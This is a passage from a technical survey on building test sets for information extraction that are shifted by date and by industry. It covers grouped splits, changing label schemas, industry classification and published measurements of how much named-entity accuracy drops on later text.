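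In Hendel's audit, with a cutoff at the 80th percentile of the recorded times, 95% of the hard drives and 75% of the mortgage loans had records on both sides. Hendel also compared models tested on the same late records and trained on equal amounts of data. Replacing some of the training data with earlier records of the tested drives or loans raised the AUC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages.

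Leaving a gap between training and test data helped only partly. When Hendel trained on records up to the 70th percentile and tested on those beyond the 90th, the advantage was 0.032 for mortgages and 0.019 for drives, and the drive figure was no longer clearly different from zero. The data are readings and account records, not text, and the models use them to predict events such as drive failures. The audit is therefore good evidence that units recur across a date cut, but it does not show how much the recurrence affects extraction scores.

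A grouped split puts all passages from the same unit, such as a court case, in either the training set or the test set. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) divides 42 court cases into five groups and tests on each group in turn. The software it uses, StratifiedGroupKFold, is also designed to keep the label proportions similar across groups. With five argument types, each group has eight or nine cases but between 121 and 165 labelled passages, because cases differ in length. The split does not take dates into account.

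The two kinds of split can be combined. Suppose a collection has one report a year from each of 1,000 companies for 2016 to 2025, and the cutoff is the end of 2023. The developers choose 200 companies at random and keep all their reports out of training. Of the 6,400 reports that the other 800 companies filed up to the cutoff, they hold back 10% for testing and train on the remaining 5,760, some of which they can use as a development set. They then have four test sets:

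| Test set | Reports | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Known companies, old dates | 640 | How well does the system fill holes in the archive it learned from? |
| New companies, old dates | 1,600 | How well does it process past reports from companies it has never covered? |
| Known companies, new dates | 1,600 | How well will it process future reports from existing clients? |
| New companies, new dates | 400 | How well will it process future reports from a new client? |

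An ordinary chronological split mostly measures performance on known companies at new dates, which is the right test for a firm whose clients stay the same. According to Hendel, a model for new units needs a test on units absent from training, while for known units it is enough to train the model on information that was available before the prediction. The four sets also let developers change the company and the date separately, which makes it easier to see how much each contributes to a performance gap.

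Aavang and colleagues put every company whose first filing came after October 2023 in the HiFi-KPI test set, to see how well models generalise to companies they have never seen. These companies are probably younger and smaller than average, so they may be harder to process than established companies held out at random. The test set also includes companies that have filed for years, so a single score for the whole set doesn't measure performance on either group separately.

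### Are the later documents simply harder?

Koh and colleagues warn that a model may score lower on later documents only because those documents are harder. Yao and colleagues tested for this by training another model on data from all periods and scoring it on the same late test set. If this model scores well, the late documents are not especially hard for a model trained on text from their time.

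Two of their datasets are text, although the task is classification, not extraction. In one, models assign HuffPost headlines to news categories. A model trained on headlines from 2012 to 2015 was 79.4% accurate on held-out headlines from those years and 70.4% accurate on headlines from 2016 to 2018. A model trained on all years scored 78.1% on the later headlines. For the other dataset, titles of scientific papers, the corresponding figures were 53.8%, 45.9% and 52.1%. So the later texts seem only slightly harder in themselves than the earlier ones.

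Predicting hospital readmissions gave the opposite result. On the late records, the model trained on early data was 61.3% accurate, while the model trained on all periods was 57.2% accurate. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the reversal may be chance, but the control doesn't support blaming old training data in this case. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the drop on any of their tasks.

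The control also has a weakness. According to the paper, the late test set contains all the late examples, and the mixed model learns from the combined training data of all periods, which includes 90% of each period. The paper doesn't mention removing the test examples from this training data. If its description is literally accurate, 21,956 of the 24,397 late headlines were also training examples, so the mixed model's score is probably too high. The mixed model would also have learned from 57,514 headlines, compared with 35,558 for the model trained on early data.

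To avoid both problems, developers can divide the late documents into two parts and reserve one for testing. They then train one model on early documents and another on an equally large sample that includes the remaining late documents. If the aim is to measure performance on new companies, the two late parts should have no companies in common.

### When the labels change

The label schema may change over several years. US companies mark the figures in their filings with XBRL tags, machine-readable labels that identify each figure. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) revises the tags for new accounting standards, and the 2026 edition covers standards published through November 2025 (FASB, 2025). A tag can also keep its name while its description changes. Deloitte's *FASB Staff Releases Proposed SEC Taxonomy Improvements* (2026) lists proposed changes to a related set of tags for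 2027, including modified documentation labels, the texts that explain what a tag means.

Companies also change how they use the tags. Martin compared 6,103 pairs of consecutive annual statements from 200 companies, and estimated that in 17% of them the company had split, merged or otherwise regrouped some lines. Tesla's 2015 report gave automotive revenue of $3,741.0 million. The 2016 report used the same tag for only $3,431.6 million of the 2015 revenue, because it listed the other $309.4 million separately as leasing. Both figures are correct, but the tag no longer included leasing in the 2016 report.

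One response is to drop labels that don't last. Loukas and colleagues kept only the 139 most frequent tags for this reason. For the HuffPost headlines, Yao and colleagues kept the 11 of 41 categories that occur in every year, which left about 64,000 of some 200,000 headlines. Dropping labels keeps the task comparable across periods, but it also removes some of the change a system would encounter in use. Both selections also used data from the test years, which developers would not have at the cutoff. They can avoid this by choosing labels from the training years alone.

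Another response is to map old and new labels to broader ones. In HiFi-KPI, this also deals with the tags that companies invent for themselves. Filings include hierarchies that place each tag under a parent, and since companies disagree about the parents, Aavang and colleagues take the most common one:

parent(t) = the tag p that the most filings place directly above t

Moving one step up the hierarchy of sums turns "OperatingLeaseLeaseIncome" into "Revenues", and further steps merge more tags. Broader labels usually make the task easier, so scores before and after mapping are not comparable. Mapping also works better when it merges labels than when it splits them. Tesla's two newer figures add up to the old one, but the old total can't be divided using the older report alone. Medical codes have the same problem, and Martin notes that the official conversion between the ICD-9 and ICD-10 versions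 is known to lose information.

The remaining option is to keep the new labels. A fine-tuned model with a fixed list of outputs cannot return a label that was absent from its training data, so it misses every item with a new label. If 5% of the later items have new labels and the model finds 80% of the others, its recall is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, four percentage points lower than it would be without the new labels.

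A prompted model can receive new tag definitions. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks for AI agents, pairs each filing with the edition of the tags it cites. It keeps the 2020 to 2024 editions separate, so an agent can look up the definition that applied at the time. Comparing such an agent with a fine-tuned model that has seen only old definitions tests access to the right definitions as well as the ability to read later text.

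The main score is usually best based on labels whose meaning has stayed the same, with recall on new labels reported separately. If a label has kept its name but changed its meaning, developers can leave it out of the main score or add the applicable definition to each document in both training and testing.

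## How is an industry-shifted test set built?

Developers first have to sort the reports by industry, which takes more judgement than sorting them by date. Reports are dated, but someone has to assign each company to an industry, and companies do not always fit one industry or stay in it.

### Industry classifications

Developers usually take the categories from one of four standard classifications:

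- The Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) is a US government system from 1937 with four-digit codes.
- The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) has succeeded SIC in official statistics in the US, Canada and Mexico. It has six-digit codes and 20 top-level sectors.
- NACE is the equivalent system for official statistics in the European Union.
- The Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index providers MSCI and Standard & Poor's maintain for investors, has eight-digit codes and 11 sectors.

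SIC is convenient for US filings because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes an SIC code for nearly every company that files with it. *Open Source Fundamental Industry Classification* (2017) explains that each code belongs to a hierarchy of division, major group, industry group and industry.

Developers also have to choose which level of the industry hierarchy to use. NAICS lists crude petroleum extraction and natural gas extraction as separate industries. A test that withheld only gas producers would leave very similar reports in the training set, because oil companies often sell gas too. For example, *CR-COPEC* (Chun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 1997 report in which Cross Timbers Oil attributes an 81% rise in gas revenue to higher prices and production. Withholding the whole sector, which also includes coal mining, removes most of these similar reports, but there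 are few sectors to choose from. *CR-COPEC* uses a middle level of 12 industries, which the economist Kenneth French formed by grouping SIC codes.

### Which industry does a document belong to?

GICS assigns each company to exactly one industry, even if it operates in several. Papenkov (2024), in *Multi-Industry Simplex 2.0*, uses Amazon as an example, quoting a business description that attributes about 80% of the company's revenue to retail, 10–15% to cloud computing and 5% to advertising. If developers withheld cloud computing companies from training but classified Amazon only as retail, its reports would stay in the training set, including everything in them about cloud services.

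One solution is to sort companies by the revenue they report for each line of business. For example, developers could put a company in the test set if at least 80% of its revenue comes from the withheld industry, and in the training set if none does. They would leave the companies in between out of both sets. If the system will have to process reports from conglomerates, the companies left out can form an extra test set.

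Papenkov instead estimates each company's mix of industries from the words in its business description. This works for conglomerates, but splitting the data by these estimates would itself make the test documents differ in wording from the training documents. The measured loss would therefore probably be larger than with industries defined by revenue.

Companies also change industry. *Learned Sectors* (2019) cites an estimate that about 45% of corporations do so over time under SIC, and 20% under GICS. The codes that researchers download may not reflect these changes. *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark on relations between accounting items, has 1,300 US filings from 2000 to 2025, but its SIC codes are the companies' current ones. Suppose a company ran mines until 2015 and now sells software. If mining is the withheld industry, the company's 2010 report on its mines would be labelled "software"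 and end up in the training set.

Because a company's industry code can change, the code that applied when it filed the report is better than its current one. A stricter rule also excludes from training any company that has ever had a code in the withheld industry, since its later reports may still discuss the old business.

Industry classifications also change over time. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021), a study of US industries over several decades, had to convert codes between editions, and some SIC industries from 1977 no longer existed in 1987. Where one broad industry corresponded to several narrower ones, the study gave each an equal weight. Equal weights work for sums of money, but a document has to go on one side of the split. If an old code corresponds to both withheld and training industries, someone has to read the document to decide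 where it belongs, or leave it out.

Another problem is that a company's documents may describe an industry other than its own. A software company that sells only to hospitals may write mostly about wards, patients and insurers. One of the finance examples in *CR-COPEC* comes from a mortgage investor whose income fell because of the mortgage on an apartment complex. If real estate were the withheld industry, the model could learn some real estate vocabulary from the finance reports.

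Developers can record two industries for each document, the writer's and the one the text is about. To test a system on unfamiliar subject matter, they should withhold all documents about the chosen industry, including those written by suppliers, lenders and consultants. To test it on a new group of clients, they should withhold documents by the writer's industry instead. Suppliers' documents can then stay in the training set, because they would also be available when the system is in use. Searching the training set for a few dozen terms typical of the withheld industry gives a rough idea of how much material about that industry remains.

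### Keeping the task the same

As in a split by date, the label schema, annotation rules, and group of annotators should stay the same throughout. If one annotator labels the banks and another labels the hospitals, a difference between the annotators will look like a difference between industries. Chun and colleagues avoided this by assigning reports to annotators at random.

But they wrote separate annotation guidelines for each industry, because different accounting items drive results in different businesses. Their task is to classify sentences by whether they explain a change in a company's performance, not to extract names or amounts. They found that sentences about depreciation expense had different labels in different industries, and that training on all industries together could confuse the model. These guidelines may suit financial analysts, but a model that has learned one industry's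 rules will lose points in another, even if it interprets the text correctly, because the correct labels are different.

For *ESG-Kor* (Lee, Son and Kim, 2026), three annotators used one set of rules to sort 118,946 sentences from Korean sustainability reports into five classes: environmental, social, governance, relevant but not clearly one of these, and irrelevant. This is also sentence classification, but it shows that label frequencies can differ between industries under the same rules. Environmental sentences make up 23% of the car makers' reports and 8% of the financial companies'.

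Every label that counts towards the main score should occur in the training industries. All five classes in *ESG-Kor* occur in all seven sectors, so any sector could be withheld. This is harder with a detailed schema. If only insurers use the label "premiums earned", withholding insurance removes every training example of it. Developers should count how often each label occurs in the remaining industries, preferably by company, since 200 examples from one company may all have the same wording. They can report recall separately for labels that fail this check.

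Developers also should not use the withheld industry to choose settings. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tuned their models only on held-back data from the training groups. To choose settings that work well on new industries, developers can withhold a second industry as a development set.

For a prompted model, a test set is industry-shifted only if the examples in the prompt also come from other industries. Chun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 examples from the same industry as the sentence to be classified, and F1 rose from 0.698 without examples to 0.734 with them. The second score therefore measures performance on an industry for which labelled examples are already available. Lonkar applies the same principle to institutions: samples from a test institution can no longer test generalisation once developers have used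 them to adapt the system.

### One fixed industry, each industry in turn, or only one in training

Withholding one fixed industry requires training only one model and makes it easy for different teams to compare results. It estimates the performance loss in that industry, which is what a company needs to know if it has trained a system on bank reports and is about to sell it to hospitals. Adding more hospital reports makes the estimate for hospitals more precise, but doesn't show how well the system would do on airline reports.

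Developers can test on more industries by withholding each one in turn. With five industries, they train five models, each on four industries, and test each model on the one it has not seen. The average loss estimates what to expect in another industry of a similar kind. To keep difficult industries from distorting the result, developers can compare each model with a second one that has trained on the withheld industry, the same control used for later documents.

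Five industries are still a small sample. Suppose the losses are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 15 points of F1. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the standard error is 5.1/√5 = 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 13.4 points. Even this interval assumes that the five industries are a random sample and that their losses are independent, but any two of the five models share three training industries. The average also doesn't show the range from 2 to 15, which matters more to someone about to enter a particular industry. Lonkar recommends reporting every group separately, along with their unweighted average, if nobody knows how common each group will be in use.

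The number of companies in each industry also matters. *ESG-Kor* has 16 reports and 18,886 sentences for steel, all from one company, POSCO. Its IT sector consists of a single report from NAVER. A lower score on steel could reflect the way POSCO writes rather than the industry, and the dataset has no other steel company to compare it with.

Training on a single industry estimates how much performance a team loses by starting with a narrow dataset. In the most detailed test in *CR-COPEC*, Chun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 copies of BERT, each on 3,500 sentences from a different industry, and tested every copy on all 12 industries. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is scaled here from 0 to 100.

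Models averaged 64.7 on their own industry and 57.5 on the others, a loss of about 7 points. Every industry is used to test all 12 models, so differences in difficulty between industries do not affect this comparison. But the 132 scores on unfamiliar industries come from just 12 training samples and 12 test sets, so they are much less informative than 132 independent scores.

The losses also varied with the training industry. The model trained on chemicals had the highest average score across all 12 industries, 65.6, and the model trained on finance had the lowest, 44.5. Even on the finance test set, the finance model scored only 42.4, lower than ten of the other eleven models. The retail model scored 59.5 on the same set.

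Chun and colleagues attribute this to the special character of finance. Another possible cause is that only 2.2% of the finance sentences in the training data explain a change in performance, compared with 5.7% in chemicals. Equal samples of 3,500 sentences would therefore contain about 77 positive examples for finance and 199 for chemicals. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the health model averaged 62.7 with about 98 positive examples. Still, samples of equal size may not be equally informative, so the test would be worth repeating with equal numbers of positive examples.

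Training on a single industry probably overstates how much performance would drop on a new industry for teams with broader data. A model trained on ten industries is more likely to have learned phrasing that also occurs in the eleventh. When Chun and colleagues trained BERT on all industries and far more sentences, it scored 85.1 on their main test set. That score isn't directly comparable, because the test industries were also in the training data, but it shows how much the small single-industry samples limited the models.

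### Choosing industries because scores fall there

Developers can also use model results to choose what to withhold, as Gardner and colleagues did for TableShift, a set of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables of data such as survey answers and hospital records. They included only tasks on which well-tuned standard models showed a statistically significant gap between performance on the withheld data and on data like that used in training.

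In one task, models predict whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The data list 21 sources of admission. After trying several, Gardner and colleagues withheld patients who came through the emergency room, which gave an accuracy gap of 5.9 percentage points. In another task, models predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Splitting the data by hospital produced no gap, so they trained on patients in their first 47 hours of intensive care and tested on patients who had been there longer, which gave a gap of 6.1 points.

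This suits a stress test for methods meant to reduce losses, as did the cutoff in *Wild-Time*, which Yao and colleagues chose because it gave the largest drop. But the results do not estimate a typical loss. The average gap across the 15 tasks is 8.4 points and the median is 5.1, and both would be lower if the benchmark included cases like the split by hospital. The absence of a gap in that split is a useful result for someone who wants to know whether a model will work at another hospital.

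Choosing the industry with the largest measured loss exaggerates the loss even if all industries are equally difficult. Suppose the true loss is 5 points in each of ten industries, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of the ten measured losses will be about 5 + 1.54 × 2 = 8.1 points on average. The extra 3 points are due to chance and would tend to disappear on a new sample of documents from the same industry. If the industries do differ, the choice adds a second bias, because the worst industry is not typical.

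Selecting industries by the size of their gap can also favour a particular kind of shift. Across the TableShift tasks, the gap had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in label frequencies. An extraction benchmark built this way may therefore end up with industries that have an unusual label mix, like finance in *ESG-Kor*, rather than those with the most unfamiliar language.

To estimate a typical loss, developers should choose the industries before they see any scores. They can draw industries at random, rotate through all of them, or choose the ones where the system will be used, if they know them. Lonkar asks for benchmarks to include the reason for withholding each group, so that readers can tell a stress test from an estimate of typical loss. Developers who have already tried several industries can publish all the results, including those that show no loss.

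### Crossing time and industry

A system often has to process documents that are both newer and from another industry. A crossed design measures both changes with four test sets, like those for companies and dates. Developers train only on the known industries up to the cutoff. These are invented F1 scores for one model:

| | Up to the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Known industries | 90 | 84 |
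| New industries | 80 | 70 |

Later documents cost 6 points in known industries, and new industries cost 10 points before the cutoff. If the two losses simply added up, the score for later documents from new industries would be 90 − 6 − 10 = 74. It is 70, so the combination costs a further 4 points:

Extra loss = (known, late) + (new, early) − (known, early) − (new, late) = 84 + 80 − 90 − 70 = 4

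For a vendor entering a new industry next year, the relevant score is 70. An ordinary industry-shifted test on old documents would have given 80, and an ordinary time-shifted test would have given 84.

The extra loss may arise because a new accounting rule applies only to the withheld industry, or because that industry's vocabulary has changed faster than others'. It also depends on the scale used. If 100 minus F1 is taken as a rough measure of error, error grows from 10 to 16 with time, a factor of 1.6, and from 10 to 20 with a new industry, a factor of 2. Multiplying these factors predicts an error of 32 for the combination, or an F1 of 68, which is 2 points below the model's actual score. Reporting the four scores is therefore more informative than saying that the two shifts make each other worse.

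The extra loss is also harder to measure than either separate loss, because it contains the random error of all four scores. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error is 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points for each separate loss and 1.5 × √4 = 3 points for the extra loss. An extra loss of 4 points could then easily be due to chance.

Companies in a new industry are always new to the model, while held-back reports from known industries often come from companies in the training set. Part of the 10-point loss could therefore be due to unfamiliar companies. Developers can prevent this with a grouped split by company, so that all four test sets contain only companies absent from training.

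Some benchmarks outside extraction contain parts of this design. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) is about predicting the damages that the European Court of Human Rights awards. Its test set is the latest 20% of the judgments, split in two. An algorithm calculates how many cases of each kind a sample of 1,000 would need to match the mix of the earlier judgments, then picks cases one at a time, always taking the one that best fills the remaining quotas. The 1,897 cases left over form the out-of-distribution set. Both sets come from the latest judgments, so comparing them shows the effect of a different mix of cases but not the effect of time.

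*CAME* (2026), a system for forecasting company revenue, has a similar pair of test sets. Its developers chose the method using data on three technology companies up to the end of fiscal 2023. They then tested it on the next eight quarters, with 24 forecasts for those three companies and 72 for nine others.

*GHGbench* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes several tests of predicting greenhouse gas emissions, which is also not extraction. For companies, it withholds the US, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region in turn, but it does not withhold sectors. For buildings, it withholds each of 26 cities and each of seven property types in turn, and a separate test uses data up to 2019 for training and from 2021 for testing. This time test leaves out three cities with few years of data, so it covers somewhat different buildings from the city test, which could partly explain a difference between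 the losses on the two tests.

Researchers could build a crossed test for extraction from existing collections. Aavang and colleagues have already split HiFi-KPI by date, and because it consists of US filings, SIC codes from the SEC could supply the industries. *FinGREAT* has 50 filings for each year, and its 1,300 filings come from 1,237 companies, so few companies would appear on both sides of a cutoff. *CR-COPEC* has reports from 1997 and 2017, but its guidelines differ between industries, and it has only 36 reports on chemicals across both years.

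The main obstacle is likely to be a shortage of documents, because the design divides them by both industry and date. *FinTagging* (2025), a benchmark for extracting and tagging financial facts, covers all 11 major sectors with 142 annual reports filed over two years. That is an average of about 13 reports per sector, or six or seven on each side of a cutoff date that splits them evenly.

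## How much accuracy is lost on later text?

Most published experiments on extraction vary only the date of the text, and nearly all concern entity recognition in English news or tweets. Their results range from a loss of 18 F1 points to a gain of about 10. The results vary partly because the models date from 2005 to 2022, and partly because the researchers used different test sets and made different comparisons.

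### News from 1996 and 2020

Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built CoNLL++ as a newer counterpart to the CoNLL-2003 test set. Both sets consist of Reuters reports and have nearly the same number of words. Almost all the old articles are from December 5 to 7, 1996, and the new ones are from the same three days of 2020. When the researchers relabelled old articles, their labels reached an F1 of 95.46 against the original labels.

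They then trained more than 20 taggers on the 1996 training articles and tested each on both sets. The table shows eight of them, with the year of the paper that introduced each tagger. A negative gap means the tagger did better on the newer articles.

| Tagger | Year | F1 on 1996 news | F1 on 2020 news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe | 2016 | 91.00 | 72.57 | 18.43 |
| Stanford NLP | 2005 | 88.28 | 76.58 | 11.70 |
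| BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo | 2018 | 92.36 | 87.08 | 5.28 |
| Flair | 2018 | 92.46 | 87.31 | 5.15 |
| BERT-large | 2019 | 91.77 | 89.93 | 1.84 |
| T5-large | 2020 | 91.93 | 91.39 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2019 | 92.71 | 93.30 | −0.59 |
| LUKE-large | 2020 | 94.25 | 95.29 | −1.04 |

GloVe gives each word the same vector, a list of numbers, in every sentence. ELMo and Flair compute a new vector each time a word appears, based on the surrounding text. The last four taggers are Transformers, networks that relate every word in a passage to every other. All the taggers in the table except Stanford NLP build on pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text before it is trained on labelled examples.

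The paper gives changes as a percentage of the old score, so it lists the first tagger's 18.43-point loss as −20.25%. Two other taggers that also combine GloVe vectors with similar networks lost 5.9 and 13.4 points, so details of the implementation matter a lot.

Nobody trained a tagger on 2020 news for comparison, so the gains of RoBERTa and LUKE could mean only that the newer articles are easier. Even if they are, LUKE probably lost little accuracy from having older training data. Two annotators labelled some of the same articles, and the F1 of one against the other was 96.23. LUKE scored 95.29, which leaves little room for a tagger with newer training data to do better.

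### Which taggers kept their accuracy

Liu and Ritter name four factors that help a tagger on newer text: a Transformer architecture, a large model, plenty of labelled examples and recent pretraining text.

The effect of size is clearest for T5. Its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, lost 2.6 points on the 2020 articles, while the version with 3 billion gained 0.6. But BERT-large and RoBERTa-large are about the same size, and only BERT-large lost accuracy. RoBERTa's pretraining text includes news from 2016 to 2019, while BERT learned from Wikipedia and books.

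More labelled examples mainly helped the older type of model. Flair's gap was 7.8 points with 10% of the training articles and 5.4 points with 90%. RoBERTa-base had no gap even with 10%.

To test the effect of pretraining text directly, the researchers retrained the language models behind ELMo and Flair on a billion words of news from 2016 to 2019. The original models were trained mostly on news from 2007 to 2011. After retraining, ELMo's score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.08 to 90.79, and the gap between its scores on the 1996 and 2020 articles shrank from 5.3 to 1.3 points. Flair's gap shrank from 5.2 to 2.5 points, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score on the 1996 articles. Its score on the 2020 articles rose by only 1.2 points.

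Pretraining on recent text doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy if the text is the wrong kind. SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific papers, including recent ones, lost 7.8 points on the 2020 news. The original BERT lost between 1.8 and 3.7, depending on its size.

The test on RoBERTa gave much weaker evidence. Liu and Ritter continued its pretraining on news from a single year, separately for each year from 2007 to 2019, and then fine-tuned each version as before. On the 2020 articles, the version trained on 2007 news scored 92.85 and the one trained on 2019 news scored 93.25. They report a correlation of 0.55 between the year of the news and the relative change in F1. But the 0.4-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, and RoBERTa-base without any extra news scored 93.13. RoBERTa had already learned from recent news, and more pretraining on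 2007 news would not remove that knowledge.

### Is the loss due to drift or to an overused test set?

Researchers had tested taggers on the same 1996 articles for almost 20 years. They may have kept methods that happened to suit those articles, which would also lower scores on a new test set. Liu and Ritter give two arguments that this problem, called adaptive overfitting, did not cause the losses.

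The first compares progress on the two test sets. If taggers had improved on the 1996 articles partly by overfitting, each point gained there should bring less than a point on the 2020 articles. A line fitted to all the taggers' scores has a slope of 2.7, so a tagger that scores one point higher on the 1996 articles tends to score 2.7 points higher on the 2020 articles.

For the second argument, they pooled the 1996 articles and divided them again into training, development and test sets. Taggers that had overfitted to the old test set should do worse on the new one, but most did better. The GloVe tagger that lost 18 points on the 2020 news scored 91.00 on the old test set and 93.30 on the new one.

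Neither argument is conclusive. Better taggers also tend to have newer pretraining text, which would make the slope steeper even if there were some overfitting. Redrawing the split mixes the August training articles with the December test articles, which removes a small time shift. The resulting gain could hide a small loss from overfitting. Liu and Ritter also note that they redrew the split only once and may have got an easy test set. The order of the taggers in the table is harder to explain by overfitting. LUKE lost no accuracy, even though it appeared 17 years after the test set, when researchers had had the most opportunity to adapt to it.

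### One model per year of tweets

Test sets 24 years apart can't show how quickly a loss develops. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020) studied this in *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*. They collected 2,000 English tweets for each year from 2014 to 2019, and annotators marked people, organisations and locations. They trained a separate model on each of the first five years and tested all five on tweets from 2019. The models used GloVe and Flair vectors trained on text older than any of the tweets.

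Models trained on newer tweets generally did better. With GloVe vectors, F1 on organisations was 41.6 for the model trained on 2014 tweets and 56.3 for the one trained on 2018 tweets. F1 on people rose from 74.5 to 79.4. With Flair, F1 rose less, from 53.8 to 61.8 on organisations and from 79.7 to 83.5 on people.

This design shows the benefit of recent training data, but not whether a model gets worse after its release. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) point out in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* that checking for this decline requires testing one model on several later years. They trained a model on each year of the same tweets and tested it on every later year. The table gives the F1 with GloVe vectors first and RoBERTa second.

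| Test year | Trained on 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55.2 / 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 56.2 / 69.4 | 57.1 / 72.0 | | | |
| 2017 | 55.1 / 68.3 | 54.0 / 70.5 | 59.4 / 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 51.1 / 67.8 | 53.1 / 68.3 | 57.8 / 69.3 | 57.8 / 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 54.1 / 77.8 | 54.6 / 78.3 | 59.5 / 78.9 | 60.4 / 78.3 | 63.0 / 80.0 |

Each column follows one model through time, and a fall down the column is what Agarwal and Nenkova call temporal deterioration. Each row compares models on the same tweets, and a rise from left to right is the benefit of newer training data, which they call temporal domain adaptation. If M_ij is the score of the model trained on year i and tested on year j, and the training years start at 1, then:

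Deterioration score = average of (M_ij − M_i,i+1), over all test years j after i + 1

Adaptation score = average of (M_ij − M_1j), over all training years i after the first and before j

A negative deterioration score means that models got worse. The score was −1.3 points with GloVe and +3.2 with RoBERTa, but neither result was statistically significant. The adaptation scores were 4.1 points with GloVe and 1.4 with RoBERTa, and both were significant. Retraining on newer labels therefore helped even RoBERTa, which did not appear to be getting worse.

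### Did RoBERTa really improve with age?

RoBERTa's positive score depends entirely on the last row of the table. The four RoBERTa models with test results for both 2018 and 2019 all scored between 9.6 and 10.0 points higher on the 2019 tweets. Without that row, both models deteriorate slightly, by an average of 0.5 points for RoBERTa and 2.0 for GloVe.

The most likely reason for the jump is better labels. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro planned to use 2019 as their test year, so one of them checked every 2019 tweet and corrected the labels where necessary. They did not do this for the other years. Corrected labels should help an accurate model more than an inaccurate one, which is consistent with the GloVe models gaining only 1.4 to 3.0 points.

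Tweet length is another possible cause. Agarwal and Nenkova note that Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, so tweets from 2018 onwards are longer and contain more entities. But RoBERTa's scores did not rise in 2018, which makes length a less convincing explanation. The 2019 tweets contain 43% more entities than the 2018 tweets, so their content may also differ in other ways.

Comparisons within a row avoid this problem because every model is tested on the same tweets and labels. On the 2019 tweets, RoBERTa scored 2.2 points higher with 2018 training data than with 2014 training data, and GloVe scored 8.9 points higher. These differences estimate the loss from old training labels better than any change down a column does.

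### A rate of loss per year

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, also kept the test period fixed when comparing models, so that differences in difficulty between periods would not distort the result. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on equally large training sets from different periods and summarised the results in a temporal degradation score.

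The calculation starts from the score of a model trained on the same period as the test data, M_jj. For a model trained on another period i, the modified loss is:

D_ij = (M_jj − M_ij) × sign(i − j)

Each loss is multiplied by −1 if the training period is earlier than the test period and by +1 if it is later, so the losses rise along a line instead of forming a V. The degradation score is the slope of the best-fitting line, averaged over the test periods.

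For example, suppose the test tweets are from 2017, and models trained on tweets from 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019 score 76, 78, 80, 78 and 76. The modified losses are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the slope is 2 points per year.

Two of the eight tasks cover part of information extraction. In one, the model labels a given mention in the tweets from Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro as a person, organisation or location, and the degradation score was 0.96. In the other, it labels a given mention in abstracts of computer science papers with a type such as method, task or metric, and the score was 0.67. Both tasks give the model the location of each mention, so the scores don't include the difficulty of finding new names.

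Small yearly losses add up. A model trained on abstracts from 1980 to 1999 had an F1 of 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016, compared with 72.5 for a model trained on that later period. The loss was 15.3 points over roughly two decades. For the tweets, F1 was 68.9 with training data from 2014 and 74.6 with training data from 2019, a loss of 5.7 points.

Models trained on newer text also lost accuracy on older text. The model trained on the 2010–2016 abstracts scored 60.3 on those from before 2000, compared with 67.9 for the older model. Accuracy therefore drops whether the test text is newer or older than the training text, which matters for anyone who runs a current system on an archive.

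Most of the other tasks are classification, and their degradation scores vary widely. The score was 7.72 for predicting a US politician's party from a tweet and 0.26 for predicting the star rating of a restaurant review. The party task and the entity task both use tweets, so a single figure for Twitter would mean little.

### From one year of tweets to the next

Ushio, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter*, looked at a much shorter interval. Their dataset, TweetNER7, has 11,382 tweets from September 2019 to August 2021 with seven types of entity, including products, events and creative works. They trained nine models on 4,616 tweets from the first twelve months, then tested them on 576 held-back tweets from the same months (the "2020" set) and 2,807 from the following twelve (the "2021" set).

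The gap in micro F1 ranged from 0 to 2.3 points. RoBERTa-large, the best model on the later tweets, scored 65.7 on the 2020 set and 64.8 on the 2021 set. Such differences are hard to distinguish from chance because the 2020 set has only 1,927 entities. For a model that finds 65% of them, the standard error of recall is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 1,927), or 1.1 points, even if we treat entities in the same tweet as independent.

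The researchers also computed an F1 that ignores entity types and measures only whether the model found the right words. All nine models scored 0.2 to 3.2 points higher on the later tweets by this measure. The small losses therefore came from assigning types to entities, not from locating them.

To test a split without a time shift, Ushio and colleagues then redrew the training and development sets from the full two years, keeping the number of training tweets and both test sets the same. Scores on the 2021 test set rose for six of the nine models and fell for three, with changes from −1.0 to +1.8 points and an average of +0.6. On the 2020 test set, six models did worse and three did better, with an average change of −0.8 points. The averages moved as expected, since replacing some 2020 tweets with 2021 tweets gave the models more relevant examples for the 2021 test and fewer for the 2020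 test. But Ushio and colleagues used a single random seed, and the effect is too small and uneven to rely on for any one model.

### Newer labels or newer pretraining?

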